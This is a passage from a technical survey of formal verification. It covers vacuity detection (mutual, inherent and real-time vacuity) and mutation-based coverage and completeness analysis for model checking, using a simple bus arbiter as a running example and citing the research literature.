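The definitions so far treat each subformula separately, which can mislead. An arbiter that grants the bus at every step and never receives a request satisfies P1 for two independent reasons, so P1 still holds if we replace either g with false or r with true. But making both replacements gives G(true → F false), which fails, so each part is irrelevant only as long as the other remains.

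In *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* (2004), Gurfinkel and Chechik call a property *mutually vacuous* in several subformulas when they are all irrelevant to the result at once. In this arbiter, P1 is vacuous in r and g separately but not mutually vacuous in both. Mutual vacuity shows how much of a property an engineer could delete without changing the result.

One method adds extra truth values to the logic. To test a single subformula b, the tool replaces it with a third value M, for "matters", and evaluates the property. "False and M" is false, because b cannot change the result, while "true and M" is M, because it can. Similarly, "true or M" is true, and "false or M" is M. The property is vacuous in b if the final result is true or false, and b matters if the result is M.

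To handle several subformulas, the tool uses more values to record which combinations of replacements make the property true. One run of a multi-valued model checker can then report, for example, that a property is mutually vacuous in a and b, vacuous in c on its own, and not vacuous in e. The tool needs three values for one subformula, six for two, and 20 for three.

The method is unreliable for subformulas of mixed polarity. In AG(b → b), the tool evaluates M → M to M and wrongly reports that b matters. A verdict of "vacuous" is still trustworthy in such cases. Gurfinkel and Chechik treat positive and negative occurrences as separate subformulas in the rest of their analysis.

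### Vacuity as a property of proofs

Namjoshi argues in *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) that vacuity is a defect in the model checker's justification for its answer, and that the usual definitions are too broad. According to Gurfinkel and Chechik's summary, a property is vacuous in ψ under Namjoshi's definition if no proof of the property uses ψ. Under the usual definitions, roughly, one proof that doesn't use ψ is enough to make the property vacuous in ψ.

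The arbiter that always grants and never receives a request shows the difference. One proof of P1 relies on the absence of requests and another on the constant grants. Each part appears in some proof, so P1 is not vacuous under the narrower definition. In the damaged arbiter, which has no requests and no grants, every proof must rely on the absence of requests, and both definitions classify F g as irrelevant. The narrower definition therefore produces fewer warnings, but it can miss a property that holds for a reason the engineer did not intend.

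Namjoshi also aimed to reduce the computation needed for detection, by avoiding both repeated model-checking runs and long witness formulas. Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC* (2010), pursue the same aim for bounded model checking. A bounded model checker translates the model-checking problem into propositional logic, and the solver can output a proof of its answer. If the proof does not use ψ, the tool can report vacuity without another run. If the proof does use ψ, the result is inconclusive, because the proof may contain unnecessary steps. Some properties are vacuous in ψ even though every proof of this kind uses ψ.

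### How the definitions compare

| Definition | Logic covered | Cost of detection | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic, one occurrence | CTL\*, including LTL and CTL | One model-checking run per occurrence | Misses G(p → p) |
| Syntactic, all occurrences | Any temporal logic | Unknown for LTL with mixed polarity as of 2003 | Depends on unrelated propositions and on the choice of logic |
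| Structure | LTL and CTL\* | co-NP-complete in the size of the model for LTL | Can differ between equivalent models |
| Trace | LTL | Same as LTL model checking | Not robust in branching time |
| Bisimulation | CTL\* | EXPTIME-complete for CTL, 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL\*; same as model checking if the property holds and ψ is only under A | Impractical in general |
| Regular | LTL with regular expressions | In EXPSPACE and NEXPTIME-hard; PSPACE for a single polarity | Testing only whole expressions misses some cases |
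| Mutual | CTL, with a single polarity | One multi-valued run | Number of truth values grows quickly |
| Proof-based | Depends on the proof system | Intended to avoid extra runs | Misses vacuity when a property has several different proofs |

The syntactic, structure, trace and bisimulation definitions agree when every occurrence of the subformula has the same polarity. In that case, checking the property with the subformula replaced by true or false is enough to decide vacuity under all four. This covers P1 and any other property in which each signal occurs once, under operators with a fixed polarity.

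## Formulas that are vacuous in every system

The checks described so far compare a property with a model, but some vacuity is detectable from the formula alone. Suppose one engineer writes P1 for the arbiter and another adds the requirement that there is always another grant to come. Together they have specified:

**G(r → F g) ∧ G F g**

If G F g holds, a grant follows every step, including every step with a request, so P1 also holds. Replacing r with true turns P1 into G F g, so the whole formula becomes G F g, which is equivalent to the original. The request therefore has no effect on the formula's truth in any system that satisfies it, and the engineers can find this out before a model exists.

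A formula that is vacuous in every system is *inherently vacuous*. This defect matters most when engineers write the specification first and develop the system from it. In synthesis, for example, a tool constructs the system from the specification, so there is no existing system to run a vacuity check on.

### Two definitions that agree

Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (2008), considered two ways to define inherent vacuity for an LTL formula φ:

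- **By mutation:** φ has a subformula ψ such that φ is equivalent to ∀x φ[ψ ← x], its strengthened version with an arbitrary x in place of ψ.
- **By model:** every model that satisfies φ satisfies it vacuously.

The definition by model seems to include more formulas, because the irrelevant subformula could be r in one model and g in another. Fisman and colleagues proved that the two definitions coincide. If no single subformula is irrelevant everywhere, then each subformula matters in some model that satisfies φ. These models can be combined into one large model that can begin in any of their starting states. Every trace of the large model comes from one of the smaller ones, so φ still holds. Every subformula matters in the large model because it matters in one of the smaller ones. The large model therefore satisfies φ non-vacuously, so φ is not inherently vacuous by model either.

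The proof works only if models can have more than one trace. For example, r ∨ g requires a request or a grant at the first step. On any single trace that satisfies it, at least one of the two signals is true at that step, so the other is irrelevant. If every model had only one trace, r ∨ g would therefore be inherently vacuous by model. It would not be inherently vacuous by mutation, because it is not equivalent to r alone or to g alone.

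### Checking a formula without a system

To apply the definition by mutation, a tool only has to check whether φ implies the strengthened version, because the strengthened version always implies φ. It looks for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x]. If no such trace exists, ψ is irrelevant in every system that satisfies φ.

To check r in P1, the tool searches for a trace that satisfies G(r → F g) but violates G(x → F g). One such trace has no requests, no grants and x true at the first step, so r matters in some systems. For g, the tool can use a trace in which a grant follows a request and x is always false. P1 is therefore not inherently vacuous. But it is vacuous in the damaged arbiter, so engineers still need the ordinary vacuity check once they have a model.

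Satisfiability checking determines whether any trace satisfies an LTL formula, and it needs only polynomial memory (PSPACE). Fisman and colleagues showed that testing a given subformula for inherent vacuity is PSPACE-complete, so it also needs only polynomial memory.

Vacuity in a particular system is also closely related to satisfiability if we can write the system as an LTL formula S. A property φ then holds in the system exactly when S ∧ ¬φ is unsatisfiable. An *unsatisfiable core* of S ∧ ¬φ is a part of it that is enough to produce the contradiction, so any part of φ outside the core is not needed for φ to hold. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) shows that finding such cores and finding mutual vacuity can each be reduced to the other.

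### Contradictions and tautologies

Contradictions and tautologies are extreme cases of inherent vacuity. In the table, e is an error signal.

| Formula | Systems that satisfy it | Inherently vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| G(r → F g) ∧ F(r ∧ G ¬g) | None | Yes |
| G(e → (e U e)) | All | Yes |
| G(r → F g) ∧ G F g | Those in which there is always another grant to come | Yes |
| G(r → F g) | Those that answer every request | No |

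The formula in the top row requires that every request gets a grant and that some request never gets one. It is equivalent to false, so replacing the whole formula with false changes nothing.

Fisman and colleagues give G(e → (e U e)) as a formula a beginner might write for "if the error signal comes on, it stays on forever". The correct formula is G(e → G e). Because e U e holds at any step where e is true, the beginner's version allows the error signal to go off again. That version is true of every system and remains true if we replace e throughout with any other formula.

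Checking whether a formula is satisfiable finds contradictions, and checking whether its negation is satisfiable finds tautologies. The formula G(r → F g) ∧ G F g passes both checks because it constrains the system, and its only defect is that the condition r has no effect.

### Variations for different uses

Fisman and colleagues do not settle on one definition of inherent vacuity. They let the user choose four parameters.

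A parameter sets whether the tool replaces one occurrence of a subformula or all of them. As with vacuity in a model, each method finds cases that the other misses.

Another parameter is whether the system is open, meaning that it receives inputs from an environment and has to satisfy the specification whatever they are. For example, g ∨ X r means "a grant now or a request at the next step". If the environment controls the requests, a request may not come next, so the system has to grant now. For open systems the formula is therefore equivalent to g, and X r is irrelevant. In a closed system, which has no outside inputs, X r can matter because the system may be built so that a request always comes next.

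The user can also choose whether the tool strengthens or weakens the formula. Weakening replaces a part with something easier to satisfy. For example, F g ∧ X g is equivalent to X g, and the tool finds this by weakening F g to true. No strengthening would reveal it. The tool has to strengthen X g to false to find that F g ∨ X g is equivalent to F g.

The last parameter determines how close the new formula has to be to the original. Normally the two must be equivalent, but a designer at an early stage may only want to know whether a stricter specification is still achievable. For example, an arbiter with two kinds of grant might have the specification G(r → F(g1 ∨ g2)). A system can satisfy either of the stricter formulas G(r → F g1) and G(r → F g2), and the designer may realize that every request should get both kinds of grant. However, with this setting the tool reports even P1, because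 a system can satisfy G F g. Such a report is better treated as a suggestion than as evidence of an error.

For closed systems, the check is in PSPACE under almost all settings, but it needs exponential memory if the tool replaces all occurrences and only requires the result to be satisfiable. For open systems, it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does checking *realizability*, which is whether some system can satisfy the specification for all inputs. Inherent vacuity is therefore about as hard to check as whether a specification can be satisfied at all, although the tool has to repeat the check for each subformula.

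### What early checks save

Fisman and colleagues wanted to formalize an earlier idea called "vacuity without design", in which a tool runs preliminary checks on a set of properties to reduce the work of later vacuity checks against the design. The tool removes any property that the rest of the specification implies, and strengthens a property if the specification implies the stronger version too.

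These checks can save a lot of computation because they don't involve the states of the design. If a specification contains both P1 and G F g, the ordinary method would run the model checker once for P1 and twice more for its leaves. After the preliminary check, the engineers can delete P1 and run the model checker only on G F g.

In an experiment on a real design block with 50 formulas, nine of the 17 formulas in one set were redundant. This suggests that redundancy can be common, but a single example does not establish a typical rate. Deleting all the redundant formulas at once can lose a requirement, because two equivalent formulas are each redundant given the other.

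Redundancy can arise without anyone making an obvious mistake, because different people often write different parts of a specification. Suppose a memory controller is always in read mode or write mode. One engineer requires that every step in read mode is eventually followed by a grant, and another requires the same for write mode. Both may have missed that, together, these properties imply that every step is eventually followed by a grant, whatever the mode.

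Fisman and colleagues do not always recommend simplifying such a specification. The engineers may later want different requirements for the two modes, or add a third mode, and the longer version would then be easier to change. For synthesis they prefer the simpler specification, because it leads to a smaller system in less time.

### Vacuous sets of real-time requirements

Requirements for cars and other physical systems often include durations. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, give an example with two requirements:

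- **R1:** If someone presses a button for more than 5 seconds, an assist function must not then stay off for more than 10 seconds.
- **R2:** Nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds.

The requirements are consistent, since a system can satisfy both. But R2 rules out the situation R1 covers, so every system that satisfies both requirements satisfies R1 only vacuously. One solution is to restrict R2 to the time before startup, so that R1 can take effect afterwards.

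Post and colleagues define this kind of vacuity by writing each requirement as a sequence of phases that must never occur. R1 forbids a phase of more than 5 seconds with the button pressed and the assist function off, followed by a phase of more than 10 seconds with the function still off. They simplify a requirement by deleting phases from the end, and may also delete the time limit of the last remaining phase. A requirement is vacuous in a set of requirements if, given the others, it is equivalent to one of its simpler versions. Without its last phase, R1 forbids pressing the button for more than 5 seconds while the function is off. R2 already guarantees this, so R1 is vacuous.

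The algorithm translates each requirement into an automaton with clocks, which tracks how much of the forbidden sequence has occurred. It then runs all the automata in parallel and checks whether each one can reach the last point before its requirement would be violated. In the example, R2 stops the button's clock at 3 seconds, so the automaton for R1 never reaches the 5 seconds it needs to move to the next phase.

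This check detects situations that can never arise, so it is narrower than a redundancy check. If a requirement appears twice, either copy could be deleted, but the check reports no problem if the situation the requirement describes can occur. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends the more general notion of inherent vacuity to formulas about real-time signals.

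Post and colleagues tested their algorithm on ten software components from automotive projects at Bosch, each with 10 to 81 requirements. Engineers had already reviewed the requirements informally. The tool proved that eight of the ten sets of requirements were not vacuous, found a vacuous requirement in one, and ran out of memory on the remaining set.

Under the vacuous requirement, regeneration must begin within 1 millisecond if the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver is braking. Another requirement gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", but the formal version excluded 0 and 100, so the pedal could never be at 0. More than 60 requirements separated the two, which helps explain why the reviewers missed the conflict. Finding and correcting the error took about 30 minutes, and the tool then proved that the revised set was not vacuous.

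Vacuity checking found only one error in the ten components, but all of these requirements had already passed a review. A consistency check would have missed the error, because a system could still satisfy every requirement.

The main limitation is the size of the combined automaton, which depends more on how the requirements interact than on how many there are. The check ran out of memory on a component with only 10 requirements, whose automaton had 340,326 transitions, while the automaton for the component with 81 requirements had 35 transitions. For the eight sets that passed, the check took between 2 seconds and about 26 minutes. Post and colleagues expect the method to work for single software components but probably not for all the components of a car together.

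### Unnecessary elements in synthesis

In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) looked for inherent vacuity in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that separates assumptions from guarantees and allows efficient synthesis. They checked whole elements of the specification, such as a single guarantee, and individual variable values.

For example, suppose a specification for traffic lights at a junction contains these guarantees:

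1. The lights on the main street and the side street are never green together.
2. The side-street light turns green again and again.
3. The main-street light turns green again and again.
4. The main-street light is repeatedly not green.

Guarantee 4 is unnecessary because it follows from guarantees 1 and 2. A value can be unnecessary too. For example, if a light can be red, amber or green but another guarantee rules out amber, no controller that satisfies the guarantees will ever turn the light amber.

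Maoz and Shalom detect vacuity by translating the question into an LTL satisfiability problem, with an algorithm specialized for GR(1). In the example, a tool can look for a trace that satisfies guarantees 1 to 3 and violates guarantee 4. No such trace exists, so guarantee 4 is vacuous. To help engineers understand a report, they also compute a *vacuity core*, which identifies the elements that cause the vacuity. Here, guarantees 1 and 2 are enough to make guarantee 4 vacuous, so an engineer can ignore guarantee 3.

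In their evaluation on benchmarks from the literature, vacuity was common and the tool detected it efficiently. Removing vacuous elements sometimes reduced synthesis time significantly, which supports Fisman and colleagues' preference for simpler specifications in synthesis. The remaining specification can still be unsound, however, because a controller may be able to force its environment to violate the assumptions. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) found that this problem is also common.

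## Measuring coverage by changing the system

A vacuity check examines only the properties an engineer has written. Coverage analysis looks for what those properties miss by making small changes to the system and checking whether any property fails. Each changed copy is a *mutant*. If every property still holds, the mutant *survives*, so a design with that change would satisfy the specification.

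### A worked calculation

The arbiter produces grants, so a natural change is to switch the value of g in one state at a time. In the original three-state model, this gives three mutants. One also grants in the idle state s0, one also grants in s1 while the request is present, and one never grants because s2 has lost the label g. The table shows whether three properties hold on each mutant.

| Property | g added to s0 | g added to s1 | g removed from s2 |
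|---|---|---|---|
| P1: G(r → F g) | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| G(g → ¬r) | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| ¬g W r | Fails | Holds | Holds |

P1 alone covers only s2, so its coverage is 1 of 3. Adding G(g → ¬r), "there is never a grant together with a request", covers s1 and raises coverage to 2 of 3. Adding ¬g W r, "no grant before the first request", covers s0, raising it to 3 of 3. A state is covered if any one property fails, so a tool can check each property separately and combine the results.

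This specification is incomplete despite its full coverage. Suppose we model the same arbiter with two idle states, s0 before the first request and s3 after a grant. The traces are the same. But if we add g to s3, the arbiter issues unrequested grants whenever it idles after a proper one, and all three properties still hold, so coverage is now 3 of 4. The specification needs another property, such as G(g → X(¬g W r)), "after a grant, there is no further grant until the next request". We missed this gap in the three-state model because adding g to s0 changed the first visit to s0 as well as later ones.

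### State coverage for an observed signal

Hoskote, Kam and colleagues at Intel proposed this way of measuring coverage in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (1999) to estimate how complete a set of verified properties is. The engineer chooses an *observed signal*, such as g, and coverage is the percentage of reachable states in which flipping that signal's value would make a property fail.

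Applied literally, the definition gives strange results for properties about what eventually happens. Suppose the arbiter holds each grant for two steps, so that two states in a row have the label g. Removing g from either state leaves it in the other, so P1 still holds. P1 therefore covers no states, although it requires a grant. Hoskote solves this in *Property coverage in formal verification*, an Intel patent on the method, by transforming the formula before measuring its coverage.

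The transformation introduces a copy of the signal, g′, which has the same value as g. The tool then mutates only the copy. It rewrites F g as

F g ∧ (¬g U g′)

This is equivalent to F g as long as g and g′ agree. But the second part requires g′ to be true at the first step where g is true, so removing g′ from the first grant state makes the formula fail. The first grant state is now covered, but the second is not.

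The tool can compute this without building any mutants. It works through the formula from the outside in, tracking the states where the rest of the formula has to hold. For P1 in the original arbiter, G gives all three states, and the condition r narrows them to s1. F g then leads forward to the first state with a grant, s2. The value of g in s2 decides whether the formula holds, so s2 is covered. This takes about as much computation as model checking.

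Hoskote applied the method to three circuits from a microprocessor design:

| Circuit | Observed signal | Properties | Coverage | Time to verify | Time to estimate coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority buffer | High-priority count | 5 | 100% | 59.28 s | 60.41 s |
| Priority buffer | Low-priority count | 5 | 99.98% | 61.37 s | 71.26 s |
| Circular queue | Wrap bit | 5 | 60.08% | 8.3 s | 7.46 s |
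| Circular queue | Full | 2 | 100% | 1.55 s | 1.52 s |
| Circular queue | Empty | 2 | 100% | 1.51 s | 1.55 s |
| Pipeline | Output | 8 | 74.36% | 3.58 s | 7.42 s |

The smallest gap, the missing 0.02% in the priority buffer, was also the most important. It came from a case in which the buffer is empty and low-priority entries arrive. When the engineers wrote a property for this case, it failed and revealed a bug in the buffer. A coverage percentage is therefore a poor guide to the importance of what is missing, and the list of uncovered states is more useful.

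The circular queue has a wrap bit that should toggle whenever the read or write pointer passes the end of the queue. After inspecting the uncovered states, the engineers added three properties, but coverage was still below 100%. They then had the tool print traces leading to the remaining uncovered states. The traces showed that no property checked the wrap bit when the write pointer wrapped around while the stall signal was on. Adding one more property brought coverage to 100%. They also reached 100% in the pipeline by improving the properties.

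The models were small, with 15 to 38 variables, and the evidence comes from the method's inventor. Still, the engineers had already verified these properties, and they had missed something for three of the six signals.

The method's main weakness is that its results depend on how the engineer writes a property. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that a tautology such as "if g then g" covers every state where g is true, though no mutant could violate it. The algorithm also handles only a part of CTL that excludes "or" between two subformulas with time operators. In *Dos and don'ts of CTL state coverage estimation*, Jayakumar, Purandare and Somenzi (2003) extended the algorithm to a larger part of CTL and used three case studies to derive recommendations for users.

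### Comparing the design with what the specification allows

In the same year, *Have I Written Enough Properties?* (Katz, Grumberg and Geist, 1999) proposed comparing the design with a *tableau* instead of using mutants. The tableau is a model built from the specification that satisfies it and includes every behaviour it allows. A design that satisfies the specification can do only what the tableau can do, so the tool looks for things that the tableau can do and the design cannot.

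The method reports which of the tableau's starting states, other states and transitions have no counterpart in the design. Suppose the arbiter's specification consists of G(g → ¬r) and ¬g W r. The tableau can start with a request, while the arbiter always starts idle. After the first request, the tableau can grant twice in a row, which the arbiter never does. For each difference, the engineer has to decide whether the specification is too loose or the design is missing something.

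Katz and colleagues tried this on an arbiter with two requesters that take turns. They deleted the property that forbids simultaneous grants and modified the arbiter to violate it. The modified arbiter passed the weakened specification, but the comparison reported a state in which both grants were on. It also exposed a restriction on one input that had kept some request patterns from occurring. Mutating the design might not have revealed this restriction, because it was in the environment.

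The tool also reports when several states of the design correspond to one state of the tableau. This can mean that the design is more complicated than necessary. For example, the tool detected redundancy in a version of the two-requester arbiter that unnecessarily stored the previous requests in extra variables.

If the tool finds no differences between the tableau and the design, they are bisimilar and the engineers can stop writing properties. But Chockler and colleagues consider this standard too strict, because a specification should usually be much more abstract than the design. P1 allows an arbiter to take one step or fifty to answer a request, and a designer may well want to leave that open. Katz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that a tool would have to filter its reports. Their method also applies only to safety properties, so it cannot handle P1. It has to keep the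 design and the tableau in memory together, so at the time it could handle only smaller circuits than model checking could.

### Choosing what to change

Most later work followed the mutation approach, which leaves open which changes to make. Chockler and colleagues argue that a tool should change only what the system controls. If requests come from outside, it makes no sense to ask whether the specification constrains r in s0, because the environment can send a request at any time and the arbiter has to handle it.

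They also distinguish between changing a signal in one state and fixing it everywhere. In a circuit, the values of the control signals determine the current state, so switching one of them in a state means redirecting all the transitions that led to that state. Fixing a signal at 0 or 1 throughout the circuit is a cruder change but needs far fewer mutants, because a circuit has far fewer signals than states. In the arbiter, P1 fails if g is always 0 but holds if g is always 1, so it does not rule out an arbiter that grants the bus at every step.

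Mutations can also target transitions. For example, adding a transition from s1 to itself allows a request to wait forever and makes P1 fail. Deleting a transition is less informative because it only removes traces, so every LTL property that held before still holds. Deleting the transition from s0 to s1 gives the damaged arbiter, where P1 holds vacuously. A tool that checks only for failures would report the transition as uncovered, but one that also checks the mutants for vacuity can detect that the transition mattered.

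Engineers can also change the source code, by deleting a statement or altering a condition. The result is easier to interpret than a list of states, because a surviving mutant points to a line of code. Certora's *Bug Injection*, part of the documentation for a tool that verifies smart contracts, recommends putting bugs into a verified contract and checking that the tool finds them.

Even the instruction "switch g in s2" is ambiguous, because a trace can visit s2 many times. Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, define three versions:

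- **Structure coverage:** switching the signal on every visit to the state makes the property fail.
- **Node coverage:** switching it on a single visit makes the property fail.
- **Tree coverage:** switching it on some set of visits makes the property fail.

The arbiter that cannot idle shows how structure coverage and node coverage differ. It cycles through s0, s1 and s2 forever. If the grant is removed every time the arbiter visits s2, P1 fails, so s2 is structure covered. If the grant is removed on only one visit, P1 still holds because the next cycle brings another grant, so s2 is not node covered.

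The results are reversed for the property G(g → X X X g), which requires every grant to be followed by another three steps later. The property holds vacuously if there are no grants, but a single missing grant violates it. Tree coverage includes every state covered in either of the other senses, so it leaves the fewest gaps.

### Avoiding a separate run for each mutant

The obvious algorithm runs the model checker once for every state. The time for each run grows with the size of the model, so the total time grows with the square of that size, which is impractical for a design with millions of states. Most of this work is repeated because the mutants are nearly identical.

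Chockler and colleagues give two ways to share the work for CTL. One is a symbolic algorithm that handles all the mutants together. For each subformula, it computes the set of pairs (s, t) for which the subformula is true in state s when the tool switches g in state t. For the subformula g in the original arbiter, the pairs are (s2, s0), (s2, s1), (s0, s0) and (s1, s1). The tool builds the sets for larger subformulas from these, much as an ordinary CTL model checker does. The final set for P1 contains (s0, s0) and (s0, s1) but not (s0, s2). Since s0 is the starting state, P1 fails only when the tool switches g in s2.

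The other algorithm tries to rule out many states at once. It ignores the value of g in half of the states and checks whether the remaining information is enough to prove the property. If it is, none of the ignored states are covered. If not, the algorithm divides them into smaller groups and continues. For P1, the grant in s2 is sufficient, so the algorithm could ignore g in both s0 and s1 and rule out both states in one step. Averaged over random assignments of the observed signal, the running time exceeds that of ordinary model checking only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the model's size.

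In their later paper, Chockler and colleagues describe both algorithms as still unattractive in practice, because the first doubles the number of variables in the symbolic representation and the second requires procedures that existing tools lack. For LTL, they propose letting the model checker choose the mutation. The tool adds a variable that can become true at any step, and another that ensures only the first such step counts. At that step, the part of the tool that looks for violations reads the opposite value of g. If the model checker finds a violating trace, the state at that step is node covered.

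This adds only two variables for node coverage. For structure and tree coverage, the tool must also store which state it is changing, and this again doubles the number of variables. Chockler and colleagues expect this to be faster than checking every mutant separately, based on a complexity analysis, but they give no timings.

Model checkers based on SAT solvers, which search for an assignment that satisfies a propositional formula, can reuse the original proof. They often prove that a system never reaches a bad state by finding an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains the starting states, has no transitions leading out of it and includes no bad state. Some tools build this set by *interpolation*, which derives a description of the reachable states from the solver's proofs that no short counterexamples exist.

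For each mutant, the tool can first check whether the old invariant still meets these three conditions, which takes a few solver calls and no new search through the states. If it does, the mutant survives. Otherwise, the mutant may still satisfy the property for another reason, so the tool has to look for a new invariant or a counterexample. It can also replay counterexamples from earlier mutants, since one trace may refute several of them. How much work this saves depends on how many mutants these quick checks decide, and in the worst case the tool still needs a full run for each one. Some tools measure coverage without mutants, using the parts of the system that a proof relies on.

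### Vacuity and coverage as one theory

*A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) treats vacuity checks as mutations of the property and coverage checks as mutations of the system. To measure tree coverage of s2, for example, a tool can add a copy of s2 without the label g, so that each visit may or may not bring a grant. The model checker then considers every pattern of missing grants in one run, just as it considers every pattern of values for the free variable when checking trace vacuity.

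Coverage results can also reveal vacuity. If part of a property mentions a signal but the property covers no state for that signal, that part may be irrelevant. In the damaged arbiter, P1 covers no state for g, which is another sign that P1 is vacuous.

Kupferman and colleagues study how mutations relate to each other and use these relations to improve specifications. If an LTL property holds on a mutant that allows every behavior of another mutant and more, it also holds on the other, so there is no need to check both. In the arbiter, we can let g take either value on each visit to s0 and s1. P1 still holds, so it also holds on the two single-state mutants, and no pattern of additional grants in those states would violate it. We learn more about what the specification lacks from this than from two separate reports of an uncovered state. According to the paper's abstract, a case study showed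 that such orderings can help generate tighter specifications automatically.

### Mutants that should survive

A mutant can survive even when no property is missing. In software testing, an *equivalent mutant* behaves exactly like the original, so no test can distinguish them. Circuits can have equivalent mutants too. If the arbiter stores a bit that nothing reads, changing this bit does not affect the grants, so no correct property about requests and grants will fail. This mutant's survival is a reason to simplify the circuit rather than extend the specification.

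More often, the mutant does behave differently, but the difference doesn't matter. Suppose the bus has a data signal that matters only during a grant. Its value in s0 is irrelevant, and a property that fixed it would forbid good designs. A tool can compare the behaviour of two finite models, but it cannot determine from the models alone whether a difference matters. Hoskote therefore lets the user list "don't care" states, which the tool leaves out of the calculation. He notes that these can make up a large fraction of the uncovered states. Excluding them makes the coverage percentage more realistic, but a mistake in the list can hide a real gap.

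Fault-tolerant circuits are another exception, because they are meant to work correctly even when a component fails. If the tool simulates such a fault and all the properties still hold, the circuit may be working as intended. Kupferman and colleagues include this case in their theory by treating faults as mutations.

Conversely, killing every mutant shows only that the specification rules out the changes the tool tried. Two errors can compensate for each other so that no single change reveals them. Chockler and colleagues note that a tool could switch a signal in several states at once, but the number of mutants would then grow exponentially. The result can also depend on how an engineer models the system, even between models with the same traces, as the arbiter with two idle states shows.

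In *Attention-based Coverage Metrics*, Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman describe mutation-based metrics as the most common coverage metrics in model checking and a commonly accepted way to assess how exhaustive a verification is. Someone still has to examine the mutants that survive.

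## Proving that a set of properties leaves no gap

A stronger requirement than killing every mutant is that the properties determine every output at every step, whatever circuit implements them. To state this exactly, take two circuits that both satisfy the properties and give them the same inputs. The set of properties is *complete* if the two circuits must then produce the same outputs:

**Π(i, o) ∧ Π(i, o′) → G(o = o′)**

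Here Π stands for all the properties together, i is the sequence of inputs, and o and o′ are the outputs of the two circuits. The formula does not mention a particular design, so we can ask whether a set of properties is complete before anyone has built the circuit.

In the arbiter, the request is an input and the grant is an output. P1 alone is far from complete, as two arbiters that receive the same single request show:

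| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request r | no | yes | no | no |
| Grant g in the first arbiter | no | no | yes | no |
| Grant g in the second arbiter | yes | no | yes | no |

Both satisfy P1, but they differ at step 0. P1 leaves g free at every step, because a later grant can always answer the request.

Adding G(g → ¬r), ¬g W r and G(g → X(¬g W r)) to P1 gives full mutation coverage, even in the model with two idle states. But these four properties are still incomplete, because they leave the response time open. A complete set has to fix the timing as well:

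- ¬g (there is no grant at the first step)
- G(r → X g) (a grant comes one step after every request)
- G(¬r → X ¬g) (no grant comes one step after a step without a request)

Every value of g now follows from the requests.

### Searching for forgotten cases

*A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) introduced an analysis that looks for "forgotten cases", where the properties leave an output unconstrained at some point in time. It applies to safety properties, meaning those that a finite trace can violate. The three properties just listed are safety properties, but P1 is not, because a grant could still come after any finite trace ends.

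The tool turns the properties into a checker circuit that outputs 1 if they all hold, then duplicates it. The two copies share every signal except the output under analysis. The tool searches for a trace that satisfies both copies even though this output differs between them at exactly one step. If the arbiter's specification is only G(r → X g), the tool can find such a trace by changing g at any step that does not immediately follow a request.

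A search for a difference at exactly one step can miss a choice that affects the whole trace. For example, a property requiring g to keep its first value forever allows g to be always on or always off. Changing g at a single step of either trace violates the property, so the search finds nothing, even though the property does not determine g.

The analysis needs no design, but for the same reason it cannot show what the circuit does in a forgotten case. Große, Kühne and Drechsler (2007), in *Estimating Functional Coverage in Bounded Model Checking*, instead use the design as one of the two circuits. This is enough in principle, because if every circuit that satisfies the properties agrees with the design, they all agree with each other. Their method checks each output separately:

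1. Collect the proven properties that mention the output.
2. Add a switch to the design that can pass on either the output's original value or its opposite.
3. Assume that the properties hold for the switched output, and that the switch passes on the original value at every step before the last.
4. Try to prove that the switch must pass on the original value at the last step too.

If the proof fails, the counterexample shows a situation in which no property fixes the output, along with the value the design actually produces.

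One example is a memory cell that stores a single bit. The only property in the specification requires that if the write signal is on, the cell outputs its current input at the next step. The check fails and produces a trace in which the write signal is off. Adding a property that requires the cell to keep its value in that case makes the check pass.

However, neither property fixes the cell's value before the first write, so both hold whether the cell starts at 0 or 1. The check misses this because it assumes that all earlier values are the original ones. It resembles a proof by induction with no base case.

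Große and colleagues also applied the check to a small processor with 32 instructions. They had already proved its properties, but four of its seven modules had outputs that the properties did not fully determine. For example, they had forgotten to specify the carry bit after logical operations and how the input/output interface behaves during a reset. They added three properties to close these gaps.

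Other gaps were intentional. The program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, returned to 0 after the last address, 2047. Under the specification, programmers were responsible for avoiding this, so Große and colleagues excluded it from the check.

### Describing a circuit as a chain of operations

*Complete Functional Verification* (Bormann, 2009) describes a method that includes the base case and works on much larger circuits. The method came out of work at Siemens and Infineon, and Bormann's employer, OneSpin Solutions, sold it as "gap-free verification".

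The method divides the circuit's behaviour into *operations*, such as one bus transfer or the execution of one instruction. Each operation begins in a known control state, and its inputs determine what the circuit does over the next few steps. An *operation property* describes one operation by requiring that, if the circuit is in the start state and receives certain inputs, it produces certain outputs and reaches a certain end state.

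Suppose the arbiter has an internal signal called idle, which is on in s0 and s1, where it is ready for a request, and off in s2. Three properties then describe everything it does:

- **RESET:** At step 0, the arbiter is idle and there is no grant.
- **WAIT:** If the arbiter is idle at step t and there is no request, then at t+1 it is idle and there is no grant.
- **SERVE:** If the arbiter is idle at step t and there is a request, then there is a grant at t+1, and at t+2 the arbiter is idle and there is no grant.

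The tool first proves each property on the circuit by *interval property checking*. It unrolls the circuit for the length of the operation and uses a SAT solver to search for a violation, allowing the circuit to start in any state. A successful proof therefore holds at every point in the circuit's execution, unlike one from ordinary bounded model checking, which starts from reset.

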